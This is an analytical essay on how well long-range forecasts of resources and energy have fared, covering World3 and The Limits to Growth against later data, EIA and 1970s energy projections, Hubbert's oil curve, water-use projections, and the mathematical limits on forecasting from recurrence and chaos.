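Meadows and her colleagues replied that some scenarios in *Limits* included a great deal of technology and still ended in decline. Both results can be right, because they depend on whether technology improves once or keeps improving. The 1972 scenario called "comprehensive technology" assumed practically unlimited resources, 75% recycling, doubled farm yields and a cut in pollution generation to a quarter of its 1970 level. But an economy that grows by 4% a year quadruples in about 35 years, which cancels a single fourfold improvement. If pollution per unit of output instead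 fell by 4% every year, total pollution would not rise.

The same goes for the mineral stock in the earlier calculation. If output grows by 3% a year and mineral use per unit of output falls by 4% a year, total use shrinks by about 1% a year and the stock never runs out.

Continual improvement may cost too much, though. The 2004 version of World3 allowed technology to improve by 4% a year but included the cost to the economy. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, explains that these costs eventually cause a decline in that version's technology scenario, but no collapse. She also doubts that prices will give enough warning. Taxes do not cover the full social cost of pollution, and one estimate puts fossil fuel subsidies, including these uncovered costs, at 6.4% of world economic output.

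Substitution has limits. Simon quotes H. E. Goeller and A. M. Weinberg, who argued that society could live on practically inexhaustible materials such as iron, aluminium, glass and cement with little loss of living standard. They made exceptions for phosphorus, a few trace elements used in farming, and fossil fuels. Their conclusion also depended on energy, whose cost they expected to largely determine the standard of living.

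According to a study of mineral depletion on the website of IIED, an environmental research institute, depletion pushes costs up while new technology and new low-cost deposits push them down, and the price follows whichever force is stronger. Simon's theory and the later versions of World3 both include these two forces, so their presence alone does not settle the long-run direction. That depends on how fast each force acts, and the sceptics' objection applies here too, because those speeds can change.

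### World3 against the data

Every scenario in *The Limits to Growth* showed the world economy still growing in 2000, and the central one, the "standard run", put the collapse around the middle of this century. Critics have often claimed, wrongly, that the book predicted collapse by 2000. Because the projected collapse comes later, data up to 2000 cannot test it.

Turner compared data for 1970 to 2000 with three scenarios from the original study, using eight variables: population, birth and death rates, food, services and industrial output per person, remaining resources, and pollution. The standard run, which keeps the model's relations at their historical values, fitted best. In 2000 it was off by about 5% for food per person and by about 15% for industrial output per person and for pollution, which he measured by carbon dioxide. The two more optimistic scenarios generally overestimated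 food, services and industrial output per person, and projected less than half the observed pollution.

Some of the agreement was luck, since population came out about right only because errors in the birth and death rates cancelled out. The comparison of resources was also too imprecise to help. Between 76% and 91% of fossil energy remained in 2000, depending on the estimate of the original stock. The technology scenario agreed closely with the high estimate, and the standard run was only about 5% below the low one. Turner argued that a badly flawed model would be unlikely to match so many linked variables, but he accepted that the match could not fully confirm a collapse. He also did not test World3 against a simple extension of earlier trends, which might have done as well in a period of fairly steady growth. In *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (2014), Turner found that the standard run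 still matched updated data.

Herrington used the 2004 version of the model to compare four scenarios with data on ten variables. She counted how often each scenario came closest to the data, and counted every scenario in a tie.

| Scenario | Assumptions | Outcome | Times closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical averages continue | Collapse from resource depletion | 4 |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
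| Comprehensive technology | Twice the resources and exceptionally fast innovation | Decline without collapse | 7 |
| Stabilised world | The same innovation and a shift away from material growth | Population and welfare level off | 3 |

The two leading scenarios differ on whether a collapse is coming, but they barely diverge before 2020, so Herrington could not distinguish between them. The technology scenario's lead was also fragile. On human welfare, all four scenarios were within 4% of the latest value. The technology scenario ranked first because its rate of change was the only one within her margin of error, and she warned that another year or so of data could bring others within it.

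In *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), an article for the Club of Rome, Herrington wrote that she knew of no other model that had forecast as accurately over several decades. That praise may be fair for the model's account of growth. But scenarios with very different endings all fitted the data fairly well, so the model's accuracy so far is little help in choosing between them.

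*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) used a computer to adjust 35 of the model's parameters to fit about 50 years of data on eight variables. The best version reduced the average error by 18% compared with business as usual. It began with 30% more resources but still collapsed between 2024 and 2030 because of resource depletion.

There are good reasons to doubt that date. The fit improved overall, but the error grew slightly for resources, which cause the collapse. Some of the fitted values are also strange. The delay before pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to more than 110, and labour force participation rose from 75% to 102%, which cannot be literally true. Parameters like these may match the past without describing how the economy works. Nebel and colleagues found that different starting values led to different sets of parameters, though every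 version they tried still overshot and collapsed. They also warn against relying on the timing of the peak.

### Exceptions and refutations

Simon counted price rises caused by war, weather, politics or cartels as exceptions. He did not regard the 1973 oil price rise as a sign of real scarcity, because a cartel had raised the price while the cost of producing oil stayed the same. Pooley and Tupy likewise leave out war years when they calculate how often Simon would have won his bet. These exclusions make sense in a test of whether resources are running out, but less sense in a forecast of what people will pay, because wars and cartels will affect future prices too.

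The scarcity camp sets aside recessions and pandemics and treats large discoveries as only delaying scarcity. This approach is hard to apply consistently. Nebel and colleagues give the higher death rate of 2020 as an example of a short-term event that World3 cannot reproduce, but elsewhere they mention the same rise, together with a fall in human development since 2019, as part of a turnaround in the data. Pandemic deaths are weak evidence for World3 because the model leaves pandemics out.

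The share of an economy's effort that goes into obtaining resources would be a better test. According to figures Simon quotes, extractive industries, including farming, fell from nearly 50% of national output in 1890 to 3.7% in 1988. If that share rose for several decades, across most metals and fuels and without a cartel or price controls to explain it, the rise would be strong evidence against Simon's theory. It would be evidence against World3 if extraction still took only a small share of capital long after half the original resources had gone.

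Testing World3 requires knowing how large the original resource stock was. Turner's high estimate for fossil energy is two and a half times his low one. On the low estimate, the capital needed for extraction should begin to rise noticeably around 2030, but on the high estimate that could happen decades later. If extraction still took little capital in 2040, a defender of World3 could reasonably blame the low estimate before giving up the model.

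## How past projections of energy, oil, minerals and water turned out

The collapse that World3 projects lies in the future, so nobody can check it yet, but many other long-range projections have reached their target dates. American energy forecasters of the 1960s and 1970s often chose 2000 as their target year because it was a round number, so dozens of their forecasts can be compared with the same outcome.

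### American energy use in 2000

Craig and colleagues compared these forecasts, many of which came from a Department of Energy review of work from the 1970s, with the 103 exajoules that the country actually used. Actual use was at the very bottom of the forecast range, lower than almost any forecaster had considered plausible.

| Forecast | Published | Projected use in 2000 (exajoules) | Too high by | Excess growth per year |
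|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, medium case | 1963 | 141 | 37% | 0.9% |
| Dupree and West | 1972 | 201 | 95% | 2.4% |
| Dupree, revised | 1975 | 172 | 67% | 2.1% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson | 1979 | 168 | 63% | 2.4% |

The last column shows how much a forecaster would have to overestimate yearly growth, from publication until 2000, to produce each error. The forecast that covered the longest period had the smallest error, so length alone cannot explain the errors.

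Dupree and West expected energy use to keep growing about as fast as it had in the previous two decades. Judging by their figures, the country used about 75 exajoules in 1972. Their projection for 2000 was 98 exajoules too high, whereas a projection of no growth would have been 28 too low. After the oil embargo, Dupree allowed for higher prices and new government policies, but this removed less than a third of the eventual error. Hudson and Jorgenson did hardly better, although their price assumptions were accurate.

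The exception was the physicist Amory Lovins, whose low-energy scenario from the 1970s matched total energy use in 2000 almost exactly. He wanted to show that the country could choose a different path, based on efficiency and renewable energy. But much else in the scenario was wrong. It projected that energy use would be falling by 2000, while actual use rose by 1.7% a year during the 1990s. It also projected no nuclear power by then and a far larger share of renewable energy than the 7% the country reached.

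### How two errors can cancel

The forecast of energy use in 1980 in *Resources in America's Future*, a study by the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, was about right. Two decades after the study, its lead author, Hans Landsberg, found that two errors had cancelled out (Landsberg 1985, in *Energy in Transition*). His team had assumed steady growth, but actual use grew faster than that until about 1970 and much more slowly after the oil embargo.

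The same projection can look too low, accurate or far too high, depending on the year in which it is checked. Suppose a forecaster projects growth of 3% a year from 1960, but use grows by 4.5% a year until 1970 and by 1.5% a year afterwards. The projection is 13% too low for 1970, almost exactly right for 1980 and 34% too high for 2000.

Landsberg's real forecast followed a similar course and ended 37% too high. He concluded that a forecaster is "a captive of the time of writing or calculating", usually without knowing it.

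### EIA's yearly outlooks

EIA's official projections also contained errors that offset one another. O'Neill and Desai (2003), in *The Accuracy of Past Projections of U.S. Energy Consumption*, examined the outlooks EIA published since 1982. Projections of total energy use were off by about 2% on average up to nine years ahead, and by about 4% at 10 to 13 years. At the longer horizons, they tended to be too low.

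Those errors were small because much larger ones offset each other. Energy use equals economic output multiplied by energy intensity. EIA's projections for ten or more years ahead were more than 15% too high for output and more than 15% too low for energy intensity. If projected output is 18% too high and projected intensity is 18% too low, projected energy use is only about 3% too low. O'Neill and Desai warn that improving just one of the two projections would make the projected total less accurate.

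They also split each error in total energy use into three parts:

visible error = baseline error + trend error − variability

The baseline error is a mistake about energy use in the starting year, and the trend error is a mistake about the long-run path. Variability is how far actual use in a particular year lies above or below its own trend, perhaps because of the weather. Suppose an outlook starts 1 unit too high, its trend falls 3 units short by the tenth year, and a cold winter that year raises actual use 1 unit above trend. The total error is 1 − 3 − 1 = −3, so the projection is 3 units too low.

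Variability accounted for about half the visible error up to seven years ahead. Beyond that, the trend error was two to three times as large. EIA's model is not designed to predict yearly swings, so an error of about 1% would remain even if the starting value and the trend were perfect.

O'Neill and Desai found no clear improvement since 1982 in the accuracy of EIA's projections of energy use, output or energy intensity. For its 1994 outlook, EIA switched to a model that represented individual technologies in more detail, but the errors stayed about the same size. This supports the sceptics' view that better tools do little to improve accuracy, though the comparison covers only projections three to seven years ahead.

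Later data showed errors in the opposite direction. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective*, which covers outlooks since 1994, found that 81.3% of the projections of total energy use were too high. The 2003 outlook projected that the United States would use 131.3 quads (quadrillion British thermal units, each slightly more than an exajoule) in 2021. The country used 97.3, so the projection was 35% too high.

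The projections in the 1996 edition of one outlook were 3.8% too low for 2000, exactly right for 2003 and 10.4% too high for 2015.

One unusual year can also sharply raise the average error. In the 2022 figures, the average error was 10.6% for 2019, 19.0% for 2020 and 10.7% for 2021. The error for 2020 was larger because the pandemic pushed energy use far below its trend that year, not because the forecasters had become much worse.

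In its latest retrospective (March 2026), EIA reports that its outlooks since 2005 kept projecting growth in energy use, while actual use stayed roughly flat. It attributes the gap to new efficiency laws, the 2008 financial crisis, the pandemic and a shift towards activities that need less energy. EIA's projections assume that current laws stay in place, so they leave out the effect of new ones, but a forecaster could in principle have anticipated the shift in the economy. Projections of electricity prices and nuclear output were fairly close to the actual figures.

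EIA now projects that total energy use will stay largely flat until 2050. This projection resembles the recent past, as the old projections of growth did when EIA made them. O'Neill and Desai mention the term "assumption drag" for this pattern, in which forecasters are slow to take in new information.

### Hubbert's curve for oil

Forecasts of oil supply start instead from a physical limit, because a well can produce only what is in the ground. In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geophysicist at Shell, reasoned that the output of a finite resource must begin at zero and eventually return to zero. On a graph of output against time, the area under the curve is all the oil that people will ever extract.

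Hubbert took two estimates of the total amount of oil the United States would ever produce and drew a curve for each. Output would peak in about 1965 if the total was 150 billion barrels, and in about 1970 if it was 200 billion. A third more oil delayed the projected peak by only five years, for the same reason that a much larger stock of a mineral lasts only a few years longer when its use is growing fast.

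He later used a formula called the logistic curve:

yearly output = k × Q × (1 − Q/U)

Here Q is the oil extracted so far, U is the total that people will ever extract, and k is the initial growth rate. Output grows almost exponentially while Q is small, peaks when Q is half of U, and then falls as fast as it rose.

Dividing both sides by Q gives a simple way to fit the curve:

yearly output / Q = k − (k/U) × Q

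A forecaster can plot a region's annual oil production, as a percentage of all the oil extracted so far, against that running total. The method treats the points as a straight line and extends it until the percentage reaches zero, when the region has extracted all the oil it ever will. Suppose a region has extracted 40 units and produces 2.4 a year, or 6% of the total so far. Later it has extracted 80 units and produces 3.2 a year, or 4%. The percentage falls by 2 points for every 40 units extracted, so the line reaches zero at 160. The forecaster concludes that half the oil has gone and output is at its peak.

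American oil output did peak in 1970, as Hubbert had predicted, at about 9.6 million barrels a day, and by 2008 it had fallen to about 5 million. For almost four decades, Hubbert seemed to have found a reliable rule for predicting output. Then companies began to extract oil from shale and other tight rock, using the drilling methods that had raised gas output. Oil output passed the 1970 peak in 2018 and exceeded 13 million barrels a day in 2024.

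The method failed because it treats U as fixed, as *The Limits to Growth* treated the reserves in its table. Points on a straight line show that U has been stable so far, but they can't show how a drilling method that companies have not yet used would change it.

Hubbert's reputation also rests partly on people remembering his correct date for the American oil peak and forgetting his world forecast. In the same 1956 paper, he expected world output to peak in about 2000 at roughly 12.5 billion barrels a year. The world produced about twice that much in 2000, and output kept growing.

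EIA had far more data than Hubbert but also missed the shale boom. According to EIA, actual oil output generally stayed between its low and high supply cases. But even the cases that assumed more oil and faster technical progress underestimated how quickly output would grow. EIA's projections of net oil imports were off by nearly 500% on average, but that figure is misleading because net imports approached zero before the United States became a net exporter in late 2019, which turned even modest errors into enormous percentages.

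### Coal, other minerals and water

The shale boom also made projections for coal inaccurate, though plenty of coal remained in the ground. In EIA's 2022 review, projections of coal use were off by 36% on average, and 79.8% were too high. Among projections of coal-fired electricity generation in outlooks since 2007, 97.8% were too high.

EIA had underestimated the supply of cheap gas, so it overestimated power plants' use of coal. Environmental rules later led more coal plants to close. The high-growth cases were often even less accurate than the central one, because EIA assumed that a richer economy would need more coal. Coal use fell even though coal had not run out, as in Jevons's Britain.

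Forecasters have done better on a broader question about materials. A presidential commission studied the nation's supplies during the Korean War, as Landsberg recalls in *Resources for Freedom in Retrospect*, and its 1952 report led to the founding of Resources for the Future. In a 1963 study, the institute asked whether the United States could count on enough natural resources to keep its economy growing until 2000. Its answer was "a qualified yes". Sixty years later, in an introduction to a reprinted summary, Richard Newell judged this largely correct, at least for material resources and living standards.

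Whether supplies would be enough was an easier question than how many tonnes of each metal the country would use. Overestimating demand, as the study did for energy, also made a "yes" safer, because supplies that could meet the projected demand of 141 exajoules could also meet the actual demand of 103. The answer was still useful, and many people concluded the opposite from *The Limits to Growth* nine years later.

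Projections of water use went wrong much as those of energy did. In 1968 the US Water Resources Council, a federal body, projected that the country would withdraw about 805 billion gallons a day in 2000, three times as much as in 1965. The US Geological Survey later estimated actual withdrawals at 408 billion gallons a day, including some salt water, which was about half the projected amount.

Power plants account for most of the gap. The council expected them to withdraw about 470 billion gallons a day, mostly for cooling, but they withdrew only 195 billion. Electricity use grew more slowly than expected, and many new plants reused their cooling water instead of drawing fresh water from a river and returning it after one use. This greatly reduces withdrawals, though it can increase evaporation. A forecaster who assumed a fixed number of gallons per kilowatt-hour would have missed this change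 even with a perfect forecast of electricity use.

### Bias and scatter

An average error can hide two different problems. *Bias* is the average error when overestimates count as positive and underestimates as negative. *Scatter* is how widely the errors spread around that average. If scatter is measured as a standard deviation, the two are related as follows:

average squared error = bias² + scatter²

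Three projections that are 8%, 10% and 12% too high have a bias of 10% and little scatter. Their average squared error is 102.7 squared percentage points, of which bias contributes 100. Three projections with errors of −10%, 0% and 10% have no bias, so all of their error is scatter. A forecaster could greatly improve the first set by lowering every figure, but no single adjustment would help the second.

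EIA's 2022 review gives figures that help to separate the two:

| Quantity | Average error | Share of projections too high | Scatter ten years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear electricity (outlooks since 2007) | 3.9% | 63.2% | 5% |
| Total energy use | 9.2% | 81.3% | 8% |
| Natural gas production | 11.3% | 39.4% | 21% |
| Crude oil production | 19.4% | 31.6% | 21% |
| Coal use | 36.0% | 79.8% | 41% |
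| Real price of imported crude oil | 45.6% | 32.8% | a factor of 2.2 |

EIA's projections of total energy use and coal use over this period had a strong upward bias. About two-thirds of its oil price projections were too low, but the direction of the error depended on when EIA made them. The 2004 outlook's price for 2008 was 70% too low, and the 2009 outlook's price for 2016 was 200% too high. EIA's projections followed the current price, as Kay says oil forecasts generally do. Raising or lowering every oil price projection by the same percentage would have reduced one group of errors and enlarged the other.

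Projections of quantities can be accurate even when projections of prices are wrong. O'Neill and Desai describe a set of 1980 models whose oil price projections for 1990 were off by a factor of two to three, while their projections of oil consumption were off by only about 2%. Demand responded weakly to price, so the price errors had little effect on the consumption projections.

A bias in projections can change direction even when its cause is known. New laws have usually reduced energy intensity, and 96.2% of EIA's energy intensity projections in the 2022 review were too high. But in 1987 Congress repealed a 1978 law that had restricted the use of natural gas in power plants and industrial boilers, and gas use rose sharply. According to EIA (2005), outlooks from just before and after the repeal therefore underestimated gas use in 2000 by considerably more than the 1990 outlook did.

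The bias in projections of total energy use has changed direction twice. Forecasts from the 1970s were too high, EIA's projections for the years up to 2000 were mostly too low, and its projections for later years were mostly too high. Correcting each batch for the bias of the previous one would have made the projections less accurate both times. The size of past errors may still help forecasters choose a range around a projection.

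### Are the famous failures typical?

People remember spectacular misses, so a collection of well-known forecasts could make the field look less accurate than it is. Some famous misses were political goals rather than forecasts. In 1973 President Nixon announced a plan to end American oil imports by 1980 and illustrated it with a graph. Imports were higher in 1980 than in 1973, but Craig and colleagues report that the graph had little or no analysis behind it and served to support a political goal.

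The full record is hard to assemble because few forecasters check their own work, as Koomey, Craig and colleagues complain in *Improving Long-Range Energy Modeling* (2003). Landsberg believed that none of the 23 staff members, consultants and assistants who worked on the 1963 study had ever gone back to it.

This objection largely does not apply to two parts of the record. The Department of Energy compiled its review of forecasts for 2000 before that year, so it could not have selected the ones that failed. EIA's retrospectives include every outlook since 1994, accurate or not. However, the forecasts in the department's review all concern one country and one year, and most of them missed the same change in the economy, so their dozens of errors amount to little more than one piece of evidence. EIA's outlooks are more varied, but most of its comparisons cover less than two decades.

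Some long-range projections were fairly accurate. In *Energy Policies and Their Consequences After 25 Years*, Joskow (2003) reviewed two American studies from 1979, one by Resources for the Future under Sam Schurr and one for the Ford Foundation under Landsberg. They projected that the United States would use 114 and about 120 quads of energy in 2000. It used just under 100, so the projections were 15% to 20% too high.

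That is good by the standards of the time, but judging a forecast by total use makes it look more accurate, because most of that use already exists when the forecast is made. The two studies projected that energy use would grow by 40 to 45 quads between 1976 and 2000, but it grew by 25, so their projections of growth were 60% to 80% too high. They were still somewhat more accurate than a forecast of no growth, which would have been 25 quads too low.

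Joskow's figures for the study by Resources for the Future, in quads, also show errors cancelling:

| Sector | Forecast for 2000 | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | 22.0 | 20.5 | +1.5 |
| Commerce | 21.8 | 17.2 | +4.6 |
| Industry | 47.4 | 32.6 | +14.8 |
| Transport | 15.6 | 26.7 | −11.1 |
| Other | 7.0 | 2.0 | +5.0 |
| Total | 114 | 99 | +15 |

Schurr's team expected manufacturing to grow faster than the economy, but it grew more slowly. They expected Americans to drive 38% more miles in 2000 than in 1976, but the actual increase over almost the same period was about 150%. Without the error in transport, the total would have been about 26 quads too high. Part of the transport error may come from differing definitions, because the study started from a lower figure for transport than EIA reports.

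Both studies also assumed higher energy prices than the country actually paid. With the actual prices, they would presumably have projected even more energy use and overestimated it by more.

The International Energy Agency's 1994 outlook was similarly successful at the world level. Paltsev (2016), in *Energy Scenarios*, found that it was only 10% off on world energy demand in 2010. The agency had not foreseen China's rapid growth in energy use or the 2008 recession. The result is respectable, though sixteen years is short of two decades.

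The same outlook assumed that oil would cost $28 a barrel from 2005 onwards. After adjusting for inflation, the actual price from 2005 to 2010 was between $40 and $65. By early 2016 it had fallen to about $25, close to the assumed price.

Successful projections can also be a selected sample. If 40 forecasters spread their estimates evenly between 100 and 200 exajoules, at least one will land within about 1.3 exajoules of any outcome in that range, even if none of them knows anything about energy. A close result is better evidence of skill when the forecaster also got the parts right. Lovins did better on total energy use than on its direction or the mix of fuels, and Schurr's team was lucky in transport. The California analysts who counted air conditioners have a stronger claim to skill, because they predicted slower growth for a reason that proved correct.

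## Whether a large system ever returns to an earlier state

The California analysts could explain why demand would slow. A forecaster without such an explanation can still look for a time when conditions were much like today's and see what happened next, as an oil analyst does when comparing a new supply crisis with 1973. This method works only if similar conditions recur. The argument from the nature of the process rests on the assumption that in a large system they do not recur, or not soon enough to help.

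### Lorenz's search for matching weather

Until the First World War, weather forecasters relied largely on their memory of similar weather. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz later turned this habit into a formal procedure, the method of analogues. Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues (2012), in *The prediction of future from the past*, describe it in steps like these:

1. Record the system's state, meaning all the values that describe it at one moment, at regular intervals.
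2. Search the record for the past state closest to the present one, leaving out the most recent past.
3. If the two differ by less than a chosen tolerance, treat the past state as an analogue.
4. Forecast that the system will now do what it did after the analogue.

In 1969 Lorenz searched five years of twice-daily weather records for analogues, meaning pairs of similar atmospheric states. Each record gave the heights of three pressure levels at about 1,000 points across the Northern Hemisphere. He found "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones", as Platzer, Yiou and colleagues (2021) recount in *Probability distributions for analog-to-target distances*.

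Lorenz mainly wanted to measure how fast similar states drift apart, because that limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. Mediocre matches are a poor guide to this rate because large differences grow more slowly than small ones. *An Analytic Study of the Predictability*, a thesis by one of his students, compared 100 photographs of a laboratory flow and also found no good match. Differences between the closest pairs took 6.6 "days" of the experiment to double, but the student estimated that very small differences would double in 1.7.

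Forecasters of El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific, face a similar shortage. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren't the Key to Predicting the Current Case*, an article on a US government climate site, describes six past cases chosen for their likeness to a current one. The six cases developed very differently, mainly because the record contained no close matches.

### Bounded systems do come back

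In 1890 the mathematician Henri Poincaré proved that if a system follows fixed deterministic laws and its state always stays within certain bounds, then from almost any starting state it will return arbitrarily close to that state infinitely many times. Lorenz's failure therefore may not mean that the atmosphere never repeats itself, even roughly.

Poincaré's original theorem covers mechanical systems without friction. Hosni and Vulpiani (2017) explain in *Forecasting in Light of Big Data* that it extends to a system with friction if the system starts on its attractor, the set of states to which its motion settles, and is ergodic. In an ergodic system, nearly every path spends the same share of its time in any given region of the attractor.

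The theorem guarantees a return but gives no date. The mathematician Mark Kac supplied the average wait in 1947:

average recurrence time = 1 / probability of the region

A system returns to an earlier state, for practical purposes, when it enters the region of states that count as close enough to it. If the system spends 1% of its time in that region, it will be there in about 100 of every 10,000 observations, so the average gap between visits is 100 observations. Rarer states therefore take longer to recur on average, which is a problem for forecasters because they most need guidance in unusual times.

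The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann understood the consequence decades before Kac. His critic Ernst Zermelo pointed out that if mechanical systems always return, a gas that has spread through a box must one day gather in one half again. Boltzmann replied that nobody could wait that long. With only 100 molecules, the chance of finding them all in the left half is one in 2^100, or about one in 10^30.

### How long the record must be

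Kac's lemma also shows how much history a forecaster needs. Suppose a single number describes the system and it ranges evenly over a width L. A match within a band of width ε then has a probability of ε/L. If D independent numbers describe the system, all of them must match at once, and the probability is (ε/L)^D. The average wait is the inverse:

observations needed ≈ (L/ε)^D

For systems with an attractor, D is its effective dimension, the number of independent quantities that matter.

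| Effective dimension | 10% match | 5% match | 1% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 1 million |
| 6 | 1 million | 64 million | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 10 billion | 10 trillion | 10^20 |

With one observation a day, 1,000 observations take less than three years and 10 billion take about 27 million years. If the observations are independent, a record as long as the average wait for a match has a 37% chance of containing none, and a 95% chance of finding one requires a record three times as long. Waits vary widely around the average, and some states take much longer to return than others.

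Cecconi and colleagues tested the formula on a simplified model of the atmosphere with 20 or 21 variables representing conditions around a circle of latitude. The version with 21 variables had an effective dimension of about 3.1, and the version with 20 had about 6.6. The larger version had the lower dimension because of the settings they chose, which shows that the number of variables can be a poor guide to the effective dimension. A record of 100 observations was long enough to find a 1% match in the 21-variable version, but ten million were not enough in the 20-variable version, for which Hosni and Vulpiani put the requirement at a billion or more.

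The bare formula gives more than a million observations for the case in which 100 were enough, so it is not reliable for the absolute amount of data required, though it is reliable for how fast that amount grows. Halving the tolerance requires about 9 times as much data at dimension 3.1 and nearly 100 times as much at dimension 6.6.

*Contraction versus Recurrence* (Popovich, 2026) cites an estimate by the meteorologist Huug van den Dool that it would take about 10^30 years of records to find two weather patterns over a whole hemisphere that match to within observational error. The universe is roughly 10^10 years old. *Prediction and Inference* (Gammaitoni and Vulpiani, 2024) puts the atmosphere's dimension between 1,000 and 10,000, so Lorenz could not have found a close match in five years of data.

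Energy records are even shorter. Yearly figures from 1950 to 2025 give 76 observations. By the formula alone, the closest match to expect among them would be within about 24% of the usual range at dimension 3 and within 65% at dimension 10, which is too loose to count as much of a match. Monthly figures add less than they seem to, because neighbouring months are so alike. Pooling 100 countries would improve the match to about 5% at dimension 3 and 41% at dimension 10 if their histories were independent, but they aren't, because events such as an oil embargo affect many countries at once.

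Meteorologists who still use analogues describe the weather with as few quantities as possible and average over a few dozen matches. According to Platzer and colleagues' formulas, the 30th-best match at dimension 3 is typically about three and a half times as far from the present state as the best one. At dimension 10 it is only about one and a half times as far. A system of high dimension should therefore produce many mediocre analogues, as Lorenz found, because its best match is barely better than the rest.

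### Size causes the long wait

The formula does not depend on chaos. Cecconi and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of oscillators with unrelated frequencies. Ten frictionless pendulums with unrelated periods are another example. Each spends a tenth of its time in any given tenth of its cycle, so all ten are back in their starting tenths in only one observation out of 10 billion. Yet their motion is perfectly regular, and someone who had timed each pendulum accurately could predict all ten far into the future without waiting for the whole row to return to its starting position.

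The argument from the nature of the process is therefore right that a large system takes hopelessly long to return to an earlier state, but the pendulums don't show that such a system is unpredictable. The long wait rules out forecasting by matching the whole state to an earlier one, but a forecaster who can split the system into parts or who knows its laws may still be able to predict it.

Popovich compared the two approaches on a three-variable weather model, also by Lorenz, whose attractor has a dimension of about 2.05. The average wait for a match was 222 steps at a loose tolerance, 607 when he halved the tolerance and 1,636 when he halved it again. Extrapolating to a match within a millionth gave a wait of 2 trillion steps. A method that corrects its estimate of the state with each new observation took 107 steps to settle to a millionth. As Popovich acknowledges, the millionth refers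 to something different in each case, so the size of the gap means little. His comparison also favours the second method because the model is deterministic and has very few active quantities.

Weather forecasters avoided the problem by using physics. Lewis Fry Richardson made the first attempt, calculating a six-hour forecast by hand from observations made on 20 May 1910, but it failed. Gammaitoni and Vulpiani explain that his equations were too accurate, because they included fast waves that don't affect the weather but disrupt the calculation. The method worked once later researchers left out these waves and used computers.

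Economic forecasters can copy only part of this. They can leave out details that do not matter, but *The Role of Data in Model Building and Prediction* (Baldovin, Cecconi and colleagues, 2018) points out that economics has nothing like Newton's laws to put in the equations.

### An economy may not meet the conditions

Poincaré's theorem and Kac's lemma both assume that the laws stay fixed and the state stays within bounds. An economy that keeps growing, gaining knowledge and replacing its machines may meet neither condition. In that case, there is no recurrence time to calculate, and the economy might never return to an earlier state.

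A system governed by fixed laws may never return to an earlier state. In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, Lorenz (1963) distinguishes paths that keep coming back close to their earlier states from transient paths, which stay some distance away from every state they have passed through. A cup of coffee cooling in a room follows a transient path because it never returns to an earlier temperature by itself. An economy that builds up knowledge and equipment may also be on a transient path, but this alone would not make it unpredictable. An economy growing steadily at 2% a year, for example, never returns to an earlier size, yet its size is easy to predict.

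A forecaster can try to restore the conditions for a return to an earlier state by studying ratios. Total energy use can grow for centuries, but the share used to generate electricity has to stay between 0 and 100%. But these bounds don't guarantee a return, because a share can rise once and stay high.

Probabilities are also harder to estimate from history when the system is changing. For a changing climate, Drótos (2015) estimates them from an ensemble, a set of simulated histories that differ only in their starting conditions, instead of from one history over time. The world economy has had only one history, so an economist who wants an ensemble has to simulate it with a model, and the model's relations may be out of date by 2050.

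### How far ahead chaos allows anyone to see

Chaos limits forecasts in a different way, which applies even to someone who knows the laws perfectly. If small errors grow exponentially, an initial error δ becomes

error after time T = δ × e^(λT)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. A forecast stays useful until the error reaches the largest size the user can tolerate, Δ. Setting the error equal to Δ and solving for T gives the horizon:

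T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

Suppose errors in a model of energy use double every two years. Then their growth rate, λ, is ln(2)/2, or about 0.35 a year. If the forecaster knows the starting state to within 1% and can tolerate an error of 20%, the forecast horizon is 8.6 years. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely extends it to 15.3 years, and each further tenfold improvement adds another 6.6 years. A 30-year forecast would need a starting error of about six parts in a million, which is far more precise than energy statistics are likely to be.

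A forecaster who relies on analogues faces both limits at once. The mismatch between the analogue and the present acts as the starting error, so forecasting two years further ahead requires a match twice as close. Finding one takes 8 times as much history at dimension 3 and 1,024 times as much at dimension 10.

The two-year doubling time is invented, and whether resource use is chaotic is a separate question. Projections can miss by a wide margin even without chaos. Dupree and West's projection would still have been wrong with a perfect measurement of American energy use in 1972, because their mistake was in the growth rate.

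Even for weather, where chaos is well established, the limit of prediction is less certain than people often assume. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* (2024) traces the two-week limit to a model from the 1960s in which errors doubled every five days. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks. The article presents the limit as a hypothesis extrapolated from that model and suggests that useful forecasts beyond two weeks may be possible. Errors also grow exponentially only while they are small. In a bounded system they eventually level off, when the forecast is no better than a guess.

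Chaos and the failure to repeat both come from the growth of small differences. Lorenz's 1963 argument starts from a bounded system that has come back close to an earlier state. If small differences stayed small, the system would keep following its old path and nearly repeat itself forever, as a pendulum does. So if every near-repetition ends, small differences must grow. *Climatic Predictability* (Lorenz, 1975) adds that the failure to repeat is an excellent sign of unpredictability but does not cause it.

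### Why tide tables work

Tides are chaotic in detail, yet people have predicted them from past records since the first half of the 19th century. Pierre-Simon Laplace had worked out the equations, but the shapes of coasts and seabeds make them very hard to solve. Lord Kelvin and George Darwin instead described the water level at a port as a sum of 10 or 20 regular waves. They took the frequencies from astronomy and used past measurements to find the height and timing of each wave. They also built a machine of gears and pulleys to do the sums, and such machines were used until computers replaced them.

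A year of hourly measurements gives 8,760 observations, which is plenty to estimate the height and timing of each of twenty waves, 40 unknowns in all.

Cecconi and colleagues attribute this success to a low effective dimension. Describing the small eddies in the water would take a vast number of quantities, but the eddies hardly affect the water's height, and studies of tidal records have found an effective dimension of only 3 to 4. Low dimension is probably only part of the explanation, though, because Kelvin and Darwin also knew the frequencies in advance, and the Moon's motion will remain regular.

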